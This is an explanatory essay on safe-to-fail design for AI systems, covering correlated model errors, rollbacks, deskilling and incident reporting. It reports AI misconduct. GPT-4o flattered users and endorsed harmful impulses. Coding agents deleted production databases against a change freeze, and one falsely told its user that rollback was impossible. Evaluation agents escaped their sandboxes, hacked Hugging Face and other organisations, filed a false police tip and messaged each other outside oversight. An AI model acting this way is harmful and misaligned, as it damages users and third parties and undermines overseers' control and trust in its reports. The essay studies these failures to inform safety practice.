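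Similar arguments followed a series of failures on Amazon's shopping site in March 2026. Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports four high-severity incidents in one week. One locked shoppers out of checkout and their accounts for six hours on 5 March. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* cites a reported 6.3 million lost orders from an outage that day.

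The Financial Times obtained an internal briefing for a meeting about the failures. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, the briefing described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and linked them to "Gen-AI assisted changes". The newspaper saw two versions of the briefing, and the later one omitted the reference to AI. The newspaper also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

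In its published reply, Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool took from an outdated internal wiki. The company told Fortune (2026) that it does not require the senior approvals. It is unclear whether the AI tool was involved in the six-hour outage, so there is not enough evidence to attribute the 6.3 million lost orders to AI.

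Amazon concedes that its systems let a user error have "broader impact than it should have", so even by its own account the boundaries failed. Restricting the AI tool's permissions would not have helped, because the tool only gave advice and a person with wider access acted on it. A limit on how much any single change could affect would have helped whether the mistake was the tool's or the person's.

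Users can easily remove such limits, as a smaller case shows. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev let Anthropic's Claude Code update a website. Because of a setup mistake on his new laptop, the automation could not distinguish the live system from disposable copies, and it deleted a database with years of course material. He recovered the data with help from AWS. He wrote that he had removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion by letting the agent both prepare and carry out the changes. Claude Code can ask for permission before it acts, but some programmers turn this off to save time.

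Approval requests take time, and people who receive too many may stop reading them. Designers can require approval only for actions that are hard to undo, such as deletions, and let the agent do the rest without asking. They can also give the agent a copy of the data to work on. It may still make bad decisions, but they will damage only the copy.

### When separate systems fail together

Designers use stages, regions and permissions to divide a system into parts, hoping that only one part will fail at a time. This does not protect against a common-cause failure, in which several parts fail together because they share a component, supplier or flaw.

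Suppose two systems each fail 1 percent of the time and either can do the job alone. If they fail independently, both are down 0.01 × 0.01 of the time, or 1 in 10,000. Now suppose that a share s of each system's failures comes from a cause that hits both. If p is each system's failure rate, the chance that both fail is approximately

sp + ((1 − s)p)²

When s is one tenth, the probability is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 1 in 925. That is about 11 times as likely as if all the failures were independent, even though nine tenths of them are still separate.

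| Share of failures in common | Both systems fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 in 10,000 | 1 times |
| 1 percent | 1 in 5,050 | 2 times |
| 10 percent | 1 in 925 | 11 times |
| 50 percent | 1 in 199 | 50 times |

Adding a third system hardly helps if the same cause can make all three fail. With a tenth of failures shared, the chance that all three fail is still about 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in a million if their failures were independent. Making each system more reliable doesn't solve the problem either. If each system's failure rate, p, falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent and the shared fraction, s, stays at a tenth, joint failures become about ten times rarer, but two systems are still about 100 times as likely to fail together as they would be if their failures were independent.

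It can be hard to see what two systems share. The clinic might buy a second planning program from a rival supplier and later find out that both suppliers rent the same AI model or the same data centre. Waymo's cars drove separately but all depended on one group of remote operators. Amazon's outdated wiki could have misled any number of engineers and AI tools.

### Shared mistakes among AI models

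Even without a shared supplier, two AI models may make the same mistakes because they learned from similar data. Knight and Leveson found a similar problem among human programmers in a 1986 experiment. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities each wrote their own version of the same missile-defence program, and the versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

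Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents, using various models, coding tools and programming languages. They ran each of the 48 versions that passed a first screening on a million random test cases. At least two versions failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the versions had failed independently. Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

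Redundancy still helped. On average, a single version failed on 387 of the million cases, while a group of three that decided by majority vote failed on 131, about two thirds fewer. But if the versions had failed independently, the average group of three would have failed less than once.

Voting recovered a smaller share of the possible gain in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), in which twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming-contest problems. Combining five versions raised the share of problems solved from 88 to 91 percent, which was 44 percent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. Five versions from the same model achieved less than 30 percent of the possible gain. Mixing models helped much more than changing the programming language or the prompt.

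Language models also tend to agree on wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025; a different Kim from the flood studies) compared models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. In one set, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the other set, the figures were 42 percent and about 13 percent. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models did too, even those from different companies, so the overlap may grow as models improve.

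These rates cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't give the chance that both fail. Random guessing is also a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But a second model used as a check needs to catch those tempting mistakes in particular.

The effect on a group of models can be large. When several estimates are equally reliable and the errors of each pair have a correlation r, averaging n of them is worth only as much as averaging

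n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. By this formula, the three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, so three people would be worth about 1.9 to 2.5. Small models that estimated rough quantities in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had a correlation of 0.59, which makes 30 of them worth about 1.65. Even an unlimited number of such models would be worth less than 1.7.

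A majority vote can do worse than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote often went to a wrong one. Giving the weakest models the same vote as the best one presumably caused part of the shortfall.

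Comparing models two at a time can also understate how often they all fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that all of them failed on 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2 percent. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2.3 percent. No method of choosing among the models' answers could have solved those 17 problems. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 8 percent. An error in the answer key or the automatic grading would also look like a universal failure, and Chen had already corrected one grading program that misjudged long answers.

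Buying from a different company does not guarantee an independent check. In a small fact-checking study, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a checker from another model family shared no fewer errors with the model it was meant to replace. Combining models helped most when one tended to give a verdict and the other tended to withhold one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) grouped AI judges by how similar their errors were. Removing one group corrected 150 of 319 wrong majority verdicts. The test covered only verdicts already known to be wrong, so it does not show how many correct verdicts the removal would have overturned.

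Suppose the clinic's planning software produces a bad plan once in 1,000 cases, and the clinic adds a second program that misses a bad plan only when it makes the same mistake. If the two programs' errors were independent and equally rare, a bad plan would get through in about 1 case in a million. If half of the errors are shared, one gets through in about 1 case in 2,000, so the second program only halves the risk. The short conventional dose check may reduce the risk more, even though it covers fewer kinds of error, because it didn't learn from the same examples.

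The clinic can measure how independent its checks are by keeping a collection of plans that physicians know to be bad, running them through both programs and counting the ones that both accept. The collection should include plans with subtle errors, such as those that the first program wrongly accepted in real use.

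## Undoing a failure and keeping a working fallback

Even well-chosen checks miss some faults, and the harm then depends on how long people take to undo them. Recovery has four stages: detecting that something is wrong, diagnosing the cause, restoring the system and repairing the effects. If a bad map update strands the delivery firm's robots, a supervisor notices that parcels are late, an engineer traces the problem to the map, and the firm restores the old map. The firm still has to collect the robots, deliver the parcels and refund some customers.

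Engineers can undo a failure before they diagnose it. If they know only that the trouble began after Tuesday's update, they can return to Monday's version and look for the cause later. This can save a lot of time when diagnosis is slow, as it was in Cloudflare's November outage.

### Repair time and availability

Availability is the fraction of time a service is up and able to do its job. Fox, in *Recovery-Oriented Computing (ROC)*, defines it using the mean time to failure (MTTF) and the mean time to repair or recovery (MTTR):

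availability = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR)

Suppose a service runs for an average of 1,000 hours between failures and takes 10 hours to repair.

| | MTTF | MTTR | Availability | Downtime a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1,000 hours | 10 hours | 99.0 percent | 87 hours |
| Failures half as frequent | 2,000 hours | 10 hours | 99.5 percent | 44 hours |
| Repairs twice as fast | 1,000 hours | 5 hours | 99.5 percent | 44 hours |

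Halving the repair time raises availability exactly as much as doubling the time between failures, because availability depends only on the ratio of the two. Engineers can choose whichever is cheaper. Repair time is also easier to check, since a company can practise ten rollbacks in a day and time each one. Stanford's *Recovery-Oriented Computing (ROC)* (2003) points out that people can measure repair time directly, whereas the time to failure can be as long as 120 years.

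David Patterson and colleagues at Berkeley based a research programme on this. In *Embracing Failure* (2001), Brown and Patterson argued that failures of hardware, software and people are inevitable, so designers should emphasise recovery. Patterson and a larger group developed the case in *Recovery Oriented Computing* (2002), which describes faults and operator errors as "facts to be coped with, not problems to be solved" and reports that operator error was the leading cause of outages at the internet sites it covers.

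Two services with equal availability can feel very different to their users. Most people would hardly notice six minutes of downtime a week, which adds up to about five hours a year, but a shop might lose a day's customers in a single five-hour outage.

People are also too slow to meet the highest availability targets. A target of 99.999 percent allows about five minutes of downtime a year, which Fox considers impossible to achieve if people must take part in every operational decision. Automatic rollback is faster but can also fail, so *Recovery-oriented computing* (Candea, Brown and colleagues, 2004) recommends several lines of defence.

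The formula covers outages but not wrong outputs. A chatbot that answers every question badly has 100 percent availability. To measure recovery time from wrong outputs, a company has to count from the first bad answer, which may come long before anyone notices a problem.

### The GPT-4o rollback

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, and all users had it by the next day. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

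According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company could see by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the worst effects quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. The Decoder (2025) reports that free users got the old version back first and paying users were due to follow later on Tuesday. OpenAI took about three days to detect the problem and less than two to restore the old version. It published its fuller explanation on 2 May, after the faulty version had been removed.

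OpenAI could have caught the fault before the release. Some of its expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but it did well on automated tests, none of which looked specifically for sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the update also seemed to like it. OpenAI relied on these results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

A longer trial might not have helped, because a staged release can only catch a fault if the company measures something that the fault makes worse. People often like being agreed with, so the fault probably raised the score that should have been used to detect it. OpenAI had also started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal, which it thinks contributed to the problem.

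The rollback gave users a better model within days. OpenAI could do this because it runs the model on its own servers, whereas a developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall every copy. But the rollback could not undo conversations that had already happened. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a test, first reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations. ChatGPT responded by celebrating hunger. Someone who really had an eating disorder could have received the same answer and acted on it.

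Nobody knows how many people the update harmed. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) reports 500 million active users. If one in a million made a harmful decision because of the update, 500 people did, and OpenAI would have had trouble finding them. In its account, OpenAI promises better tests and clearer announcements but mentions no attempt to contact anyone who had acted on bad advice.

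### When an agent deletes the data

A company needs only a copy of the old version to roll back a model. Data is harder to restore because it keeps changing, so a copy from last month lacks a month of work. The copy of the data also has to survive whatever destroyed the original.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was testing a coding agent from the software company Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, although Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes. The agent then told him that a rollback would not work, but it did, according to his posts quoted by LatestLY (2025). Replit's chief executive told customers that the company had backups and a one-click restore, according to The Stack (2025). Replit also began separating test databases from live ones automatically. If Lemkin had believed the agent,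 he might have given up on data he could recover. After a failure, people need a way, independent of the failed component, to check what they can recover.

In February 2026, Claude Code deleted Alexey Grigorev's course database, and the automated snapshots he used as backups disappeared with it. Grigorev writes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that AWS staff restored the data in about 24 hours, after he upgraded to a support plan that adds 10 percent to his bill.

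Two months later, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it hit a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the backups were lost too. The newest usable copy was three months old, and the founder, Jer Crane, spent hours helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, some rental firms could not find records for people arriving to collect cars. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours.

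Railway, the company that hosted the database, later recovered all the data. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had found an access token on the user's machine that gave access to everything in the account. The deletion also made the customer's backups look unavailable, but Railway keeps separate disaster copies at another site, whether or not customers set up their own backups.

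A login that can delete both the data and its backups is a common cause of failure for both. It is safest to keep backups under a different login, preferably with a different company, and to let the agent add new copies but never delete or overwrite old ones. Telling the agent not to touch the backups isn't enough, since Replit's agent ignored a similar instruction. The Kiro outage also showed how easily an agent can end up with all of its user's permissions.

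A delay before deletion also helps. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard already had 48 hours to change their minds, but the programming interface that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same delay for the interface. The delay protects data only if somebody notices the deletion within two days. People notice a missing database at once, but they might take weeks to notice that an agent has changed the return date on one booking in 100. By then every recent backup would contain the wrong dates, so the company also needs older copies.

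Storage for these protections costs money, and the protections slow down intended deletions, including those customers request for privacy. Staff also need time to practise restoring the data, because a backup that nobody has tried to restore may not work. In October 2026 the makers of *The Challenge Sverige*, a Swedish reality show, lost the finished edit of a whole season weeks before its premiere. Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* says that a newspaper's sources blamed an AI agent, while the broadcaster blamed human factors and a failed backup system without ruling AI out. The raw footage survived, so the makers can edit the season again. But the newspaper reported a loss of several hundred days of work, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*, and the premiere has moved to 2027.

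### Whether people lose the skill to take over

When the software is down, the fallback is often a person who may be out of practice. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor checks the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the exam.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without such software at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, gives the results for 19 experienced doctors and 1,443 procedures. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of these unassisted procedures before the introduction and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true loss could be small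 or large.

The study was observational, so something other than the software could have caused the fall. The season changed, and the mix of patients may have changed too. For example, if doctors tended to use the software on patients who were more likely to have adenomas, the unassisted rate would fall even if nobody had lost any skill. The researchers still found a decline after adjusting for several differences, but they could adjust only for what the centres had recorded. The review found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill among clinicians.

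A Norwegian trial did not find a loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which is simpler than counting adenomas because it doesn't need a laboratory.

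| | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3 percent | 26.7 percent | 27.2 percent |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9 percent | 39.5 percent | 36.3 percent |

Neither group's rate of finding polyps changed significantly between the first and last phases, but the trial can't rule out a substantial loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval extends to a 24 percent reduction in the odds of finding a polyp, which would lower their rate from 28 to about 23 percent. That drop would be nearly as large as the Polish one. Some of the less experienced doctors performed only 14 to 25 procedures in the last phase, and this group may also have kept learning during the trial, which would hide a loss.

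Another difference between the two studies is that the Polish doctors were still using the software for some patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the software is gone. That would be good news for a clinic that gives up the software permanently, but less so for one in an outage, when doctors have to take over while they are still used to having help. The Polish comparison is closer to that situation. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues discuss, also measured unassisted colonoscopies after the software was introduced and found no decline, though the doctors may have improved for other reasons over that time.

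There is less evidence outside colonoscopy. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* surveyed lung specialists in 2026 for their opinions on the risk but did not measure their skill. There is reason to take the loss of skill seriously, though its size and duration remain uncertain.

A doctor would find it hard to detect such a loss in her own work. If she normally finds an adenoma in 28 percent of patients, her count in 100 patients typically varies by four or five by chance, so a drop to 22 would not stand out. Clinics can pool results from many doctors, or test each doctor on recorded cases with known answers.

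### What a working fallback costs

To work without the software, the clinic needs enough people as well as the right skills. Suppose it has to produce ten treatment plans a day, each of which takes a physician half an hour with the software and three hours by hand. If the staff put other work aside, they can spend 15 hours a day on planning, enough for five plans by hand. Every day without the software adds five patients to the queue, so after four days 20 are waiting. When the software returns, the staff can produce 30 plans in 15 hours, enough to clear the queue and that day's ten new cases.

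To avoid the queue altogether, the clinic would need another 15 hours of planning a day, which means paying about two more physicians all year to cover a few bad days. Deciding in advance which patients can safely wait would be much cheaper. This works as long as no more than five new patients a day need a plan urgently.

Growth can use up this spare capacity. Suppose the software makes planning so quick that the clinic takes on 30 new patients a day. The same staff can still plan for only five a day by hand, so during an outage the queue grows by 25 a day. When the software comes back, new cases take up all 15 hours, so the queue never shrinks. To keep the fallback working, the clinic has to hire as it grows or turn some patients away.

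Regular practice without AI takes time and sometimes reduces accuracy. In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors found a polyp in about eight more patients per 100 when they used the software. If they worked without it for one patient in ten, they would miss a polyp in roughly one extra patient per 125 overall. The trial found no significant benefit for experienced doctors, so practising without the software would probably have little effect on their accuracy. The radiotherapy clinic can avoid most of the risk, because a physician can draw up a plan by hand and compare it with the software's version before treatment begins. If four physicians each do this once a week, it takes about ten extra hours in total. The colonoscopy studies did not test how much practice is enough.

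The clinic also has to test the switchover. On a quiet morning, it can turn the software off and time how long the staff take to produce the first plan by hand. They may discover that the dose tables they need exist only inside the software. The clinic loses a few hours of normal output during the drill, which also carries some risk, so it should be able to turn the software back on at once and should keep urgent cases out of the first attempt.

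The delivery firm can pay a courier company a retainer for help during outages. That costs less than employing idle couriers, but the firm should ask who else has the same arrangement. If its competitors use the same robot software and the same courier company, one faulty update will leave all of them needing the same few couriers at once.

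## What small failures teach and what they miss

The clinic's staff may learn from the drill that the dose tables exist only inside the software, and they can then print a copy before a real outage. Supporters of safe-to-fail design expect people to learn from small real failures in much the same way.

Jones and colleagues called failure an "essential probe into the unknown". In their example, the managers of a coral reef don't know how much pressure it can take until it collapses. By then it is too late to save that coral, but what they learn can help with the next outbreak. Jones and colleagues added that this information is of little use if nobody can restore the reef. When a trial might do too much harm, people have to rely on hypotheses they dare not test. Clark and colleagues, following the physicist Wolf Häfele, called this predicament "hypotheticality".

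The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky turned the idea into a general theory of risk in *Searching for Safety* (1988). According to the essay *Carrying the Fire*, the book opens by contrasting trial and error with "trial without error", in which nobody may try anything without a guarantee that it will do no harm. Wildavsky thought this rule makes people less safe, because they lose what they would have learned from the trials. He already held a similar view in 1979, when he denied in a letter headed *Trial Without Error* that the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant refuted it.

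Wildavsky did accept an exception for large-scale harm. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that when the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe, people need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from.

AI companies make a similar case for "iterative deployment", in which they release gradually stronger systems and learn from each one while its failures are still small. They have some evidence for it. When OpenAI's staff used the company's long-horizon model, they found new kinds of failure that the planned tests had missed.

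The argument works only if small failures occur before large ones and share causes with them, and if people notice the small failures and apply the lessons in time.

### Learning from near misses in aviation

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington flew into a hill, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the approach instructions in the same way and narrowly missed the same hill. United warned its own pilots about the misunderstanding that would later cause the crash, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

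The US government responded with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics report mistakes and close calls, and NASA removes their names before it shares the lessons with the industry. The FAA usually doesn't penalize somebody who promptly reports an unintentional violation, although this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA has no power to punish anyone, which probably makes people more willing to report to it.

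Aviation suits this approach unusually well. Thousands of crews fly the same types of aircraft to the same airports, so one crew's close call is relevant to many others. The crew usually knows that something went wrong. The hill near Dulles is also a permanent hazard, so the lesson about it stays valid.

### How likely a useful warning is

A simple calculation combines the first three conditions. Suppose a system has 100 small failures for every large one, all at random times. If people notice a share d of the small failures, and a share c of those have the same cause as the large one, then people get on average x = 100 × d × c useful warnings per large failure. The chance of at least one useful warning before the first large failure is x/(1 + x).

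| Small failures noticed | Share with the same cause | Useful warnings per large failure | Chance of a warning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | all | 100 | 99 percent |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 5 | 10 | 91 percent |
| 1 in 20 | 1 in 5 | 1 | 50 percent |
| 1 in 20 | 1 in 50 | 0.1 | 9 percent |

People also need time to act on the warning. If large failures occur about once in ten years and the repair takes a year, there is a roughly 10 percent chance of a large failure before the repair is finished. All of this assumes that the system stays the same. An AI developer that replaces its model every few months may learn little about the new model from a warning about the old one.

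### The evaluation incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also reached OpenAI's internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said the company had detected the intrusion earlier that week and had found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts.

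Hugging Face noticed the breach before OpenAI did. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company found its agents' activity after a security alert on 19 July and connected it to the breach the next day. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and was told that they had already been cancelled.

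OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, in one case reaching a database with several hundred rows of real data. The earliest breach was in April. A contractor's test environment had internet access that neither company knew about, and Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation. The two organisations that Anthropic initially managed to reach had not noticed the breaches.

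That review was incomplete. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic found a fourth breach, from January, while collecting material for outside investigators in August. The first search had missed a batch of records. Axios reports that Meta also found that one of its models had hacked real systems during testing.

More cases came to light in the autumn. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* describes 20 incomplete visa applications on a US government website and a false tip to police about a homicide. In Australia, an OpenAI agent reached data held by a government agency and three other systems, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays a Guardian report. The prime minister called the privacy consequences minor.

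| What the agents reached | When | When the developer found out |
|---|---|---|
| A fourth organisation's system (Anthropic) | January | August |
| Three organisations' systems (Anthropic) | from April | 24 July |
| Australian government systems (OpenAI) | June | August |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July | 20 July |
| Police tip form (Anthropic) | July | late September |

Most of these delays lasted for weeks or months, although the developers kept records of what their models did.

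Before releasing a model, developers test what it can do, often with the usual safeguards turned off to measure its full ability. Anthropic writes that this is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". In a staged release, a company decides how many users a fault can affect. If a test agent can reach the internet, the company no longer controls who is affected, so even a tiny test is not safe to fail.

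Both companies have changed how they test. OpenAI is building more isolated test environments and now requires software to monitor the written reasoning of its strongest models whenever they use tools in tests or reinforcement learning. It had such monitors in July but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious records and later restricted some types of internet access in training.

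### Who gets to hear about a failure

Other developers and the public can learn only from incidents that somebody reports. The OECD monitors AI incidents, and its entry *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), which has an AI-generated summary, describes the attacker only as an autonomous agent. The entry is dated 20 July, the day before OpenAI said whose agents were responsible. A public database like this could not have included Anthropic's breaches while nobody knew about them. It also can't show how often AI fails, because it doesn't record uses of AI without an incident.

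California law has required frontier developers to report some incidents since January 2026. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe the law as a response to a dilemma. If lawmakers act early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for evidence, people may be harmed in the meantime. The law is meant to produce that evidence. However, GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that state officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting.

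OpenAI did notify the European Union's AI regulators. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the EU's law covered this incident but may not cover future ones. GovAI adds that the EU does not require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share the lessons with each other, which was the step missing at Dulles.

In the United States, the White House said in October that AI companies must notify affected parties and deal with incidents involving their models. Congress has not passed a law requiring this, according to Tam's late-November overview, *United States*. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Australia announced in November that it would require rapid notification, but Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that no draft law exists yet.

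Three US agencies have also published voluntary guidance, summarised in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The guidance defines a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions, without instruction, that compromise the limits its operator has set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. A "near-miss" is an event that made such an incident foreseeable or imminent. If companies use these definitions, they will report the equivalent of the United crew's close call as well as the crash.

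However, Hoefer points out that a candid report of what engineers knew, and when, could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as another engineer. GovAI recommends trying "safe harbour" arrangements, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early. Aviation has a similar system, but it mostly protects individual pilots, while a safe harbour would protect large companies. If the protection is too broad, victims of an incident may find it harder to get compensation.

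Even good reporting by the large developers would miss many failures. When an openly available model runs on a user's own computer, its developer has no record of what it does. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) calls for independent reporting that also covers agents and openly available models.

### When the small failure has a different cause

In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel later found that BP had mistaken a falling personal injury rate at its American refineries for a sign that the plants themselves were safe. But preventing slips and falls does little to prevent an explosion. The essay *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA* discusses another difficulty, which is that rare combinations of events can cause accidents in well-tested systems. Someone studying each event separately might find nothing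 alarming.

With AI, the causes can also change as models become more capable. OpenAI reports that its models mostly cheat on tasks by taking simple shortcuts, such as finding the answer on a public website, but that their cheating has become more complex as they have improved. Agents that used unusually large amounts of computation for reasoning were mainly responsible for the July breach. Task difficulty also mattered. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. A trial with less computation and easier tasks would probably have shown much less of this behaviour.

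Newer models may also behave better. In Anthropic's three July cases, the oldest model kept attacking after it had evidence that its target was real, while the newest stopped. Anthropic cautions that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison.

Tests also provide less evidence if the model recognises them. Suppose testers run 10,000 tests without a failure. By the 3/n rule, this puts an upper limit of about 3 in 10,000 on the failure rate. But if the model recognises 90 percent of the tests and behaves well in all of those, only the other 1,000 give evidence about its ordinary behaviour, and the limit rises to about 3 in 1,000. If the model recognises every test, the clean results put no limit on its failure rate in ordinary use.

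The 2026 cases include the opposite mistake, in which models took real systems for part of a test. One of Anthropic's models wrote in its reasoning that its planned action would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers' calendars showed the year 2026. OpenAI's agents continued their attack partly because they guessed wrong about how the test would be scored. In both cases, the models' behavior depended on their assumptions about the test, so it is harder to use the results to predict what they would do elsewhere.

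Tests can overstate a released product's danger as well as understate it, because they may leave out protections that the product has. After the breach, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT users get.

### Whether the warnings came in time

OpenAI calls the July breach a "warning shot", and there is a good case for this reading. The known damage was limited, and people responded to the breach quickly. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure and found breaches that had gone unnoticed for months. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also paused some training for a time. By the end of the year, governments were writing reporting rules with incidents like these in mind. If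 these changes later stop a more capable model from escaping, people will have learned from the July breach what Wildavsky hoped they would learn from small failures.

But the July breach was also the larger failure that earlier, smaller ones should have prevented. In May, OpenAI's agents first left messages for each other in a shared software tool, although they were supposed to work separately. Late that month, a team at the company saw the messages and found that the agents had internet access they should not have had. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and Axios reports that the staff on call decided the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity crashed the shared tool. The security team repaired the tool and removed the access they knew about, but the people in charge didn't know about the messages or understand their significance. The tests resumed, and by 8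 July the agents were back on the internet.

The small failures came before the large one, shared a cause with it, and were noticed. But the lesson did not reach the people who could have stopped the tests, much as United's warning did not reach TWA. OpenAI acknowledges that it should have responded earlier to some of these signals, and it has written clearer rules on who must respond and who can stop a run. These rules will help only if staff follow them under pressure. In September, another OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions, but this time OpenAI stopped the training run.

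According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked two outside AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. They could therefore say little about why the early warnings in May and June were missed. GovAI wants independent investigations to be mandatory for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.

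### Who bears the early failures

The people harmed by a failure are often not the ones who benefit from what it teaches. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. The people who acted on GPT-4o's flattery had at least chosen to use ChatGPT, but few could have known they were helping to test an update.

Defenders of early release reply that delay also harms people. *Risks in the Modern World*, published by CEI, a free-market advocacy group, recounts Wildavsky's proposal that safety rules should save more people than they kill. Suppose a diagnostic tool would save 50 patients a year, but its early faults would kill 10 others in the first year. Another year of testing would prevent those 10 deaths, but the 50 patients the tool would have saved that year would die. Before anyone knows who will be in which group, a patient has good reason to prefer early release.

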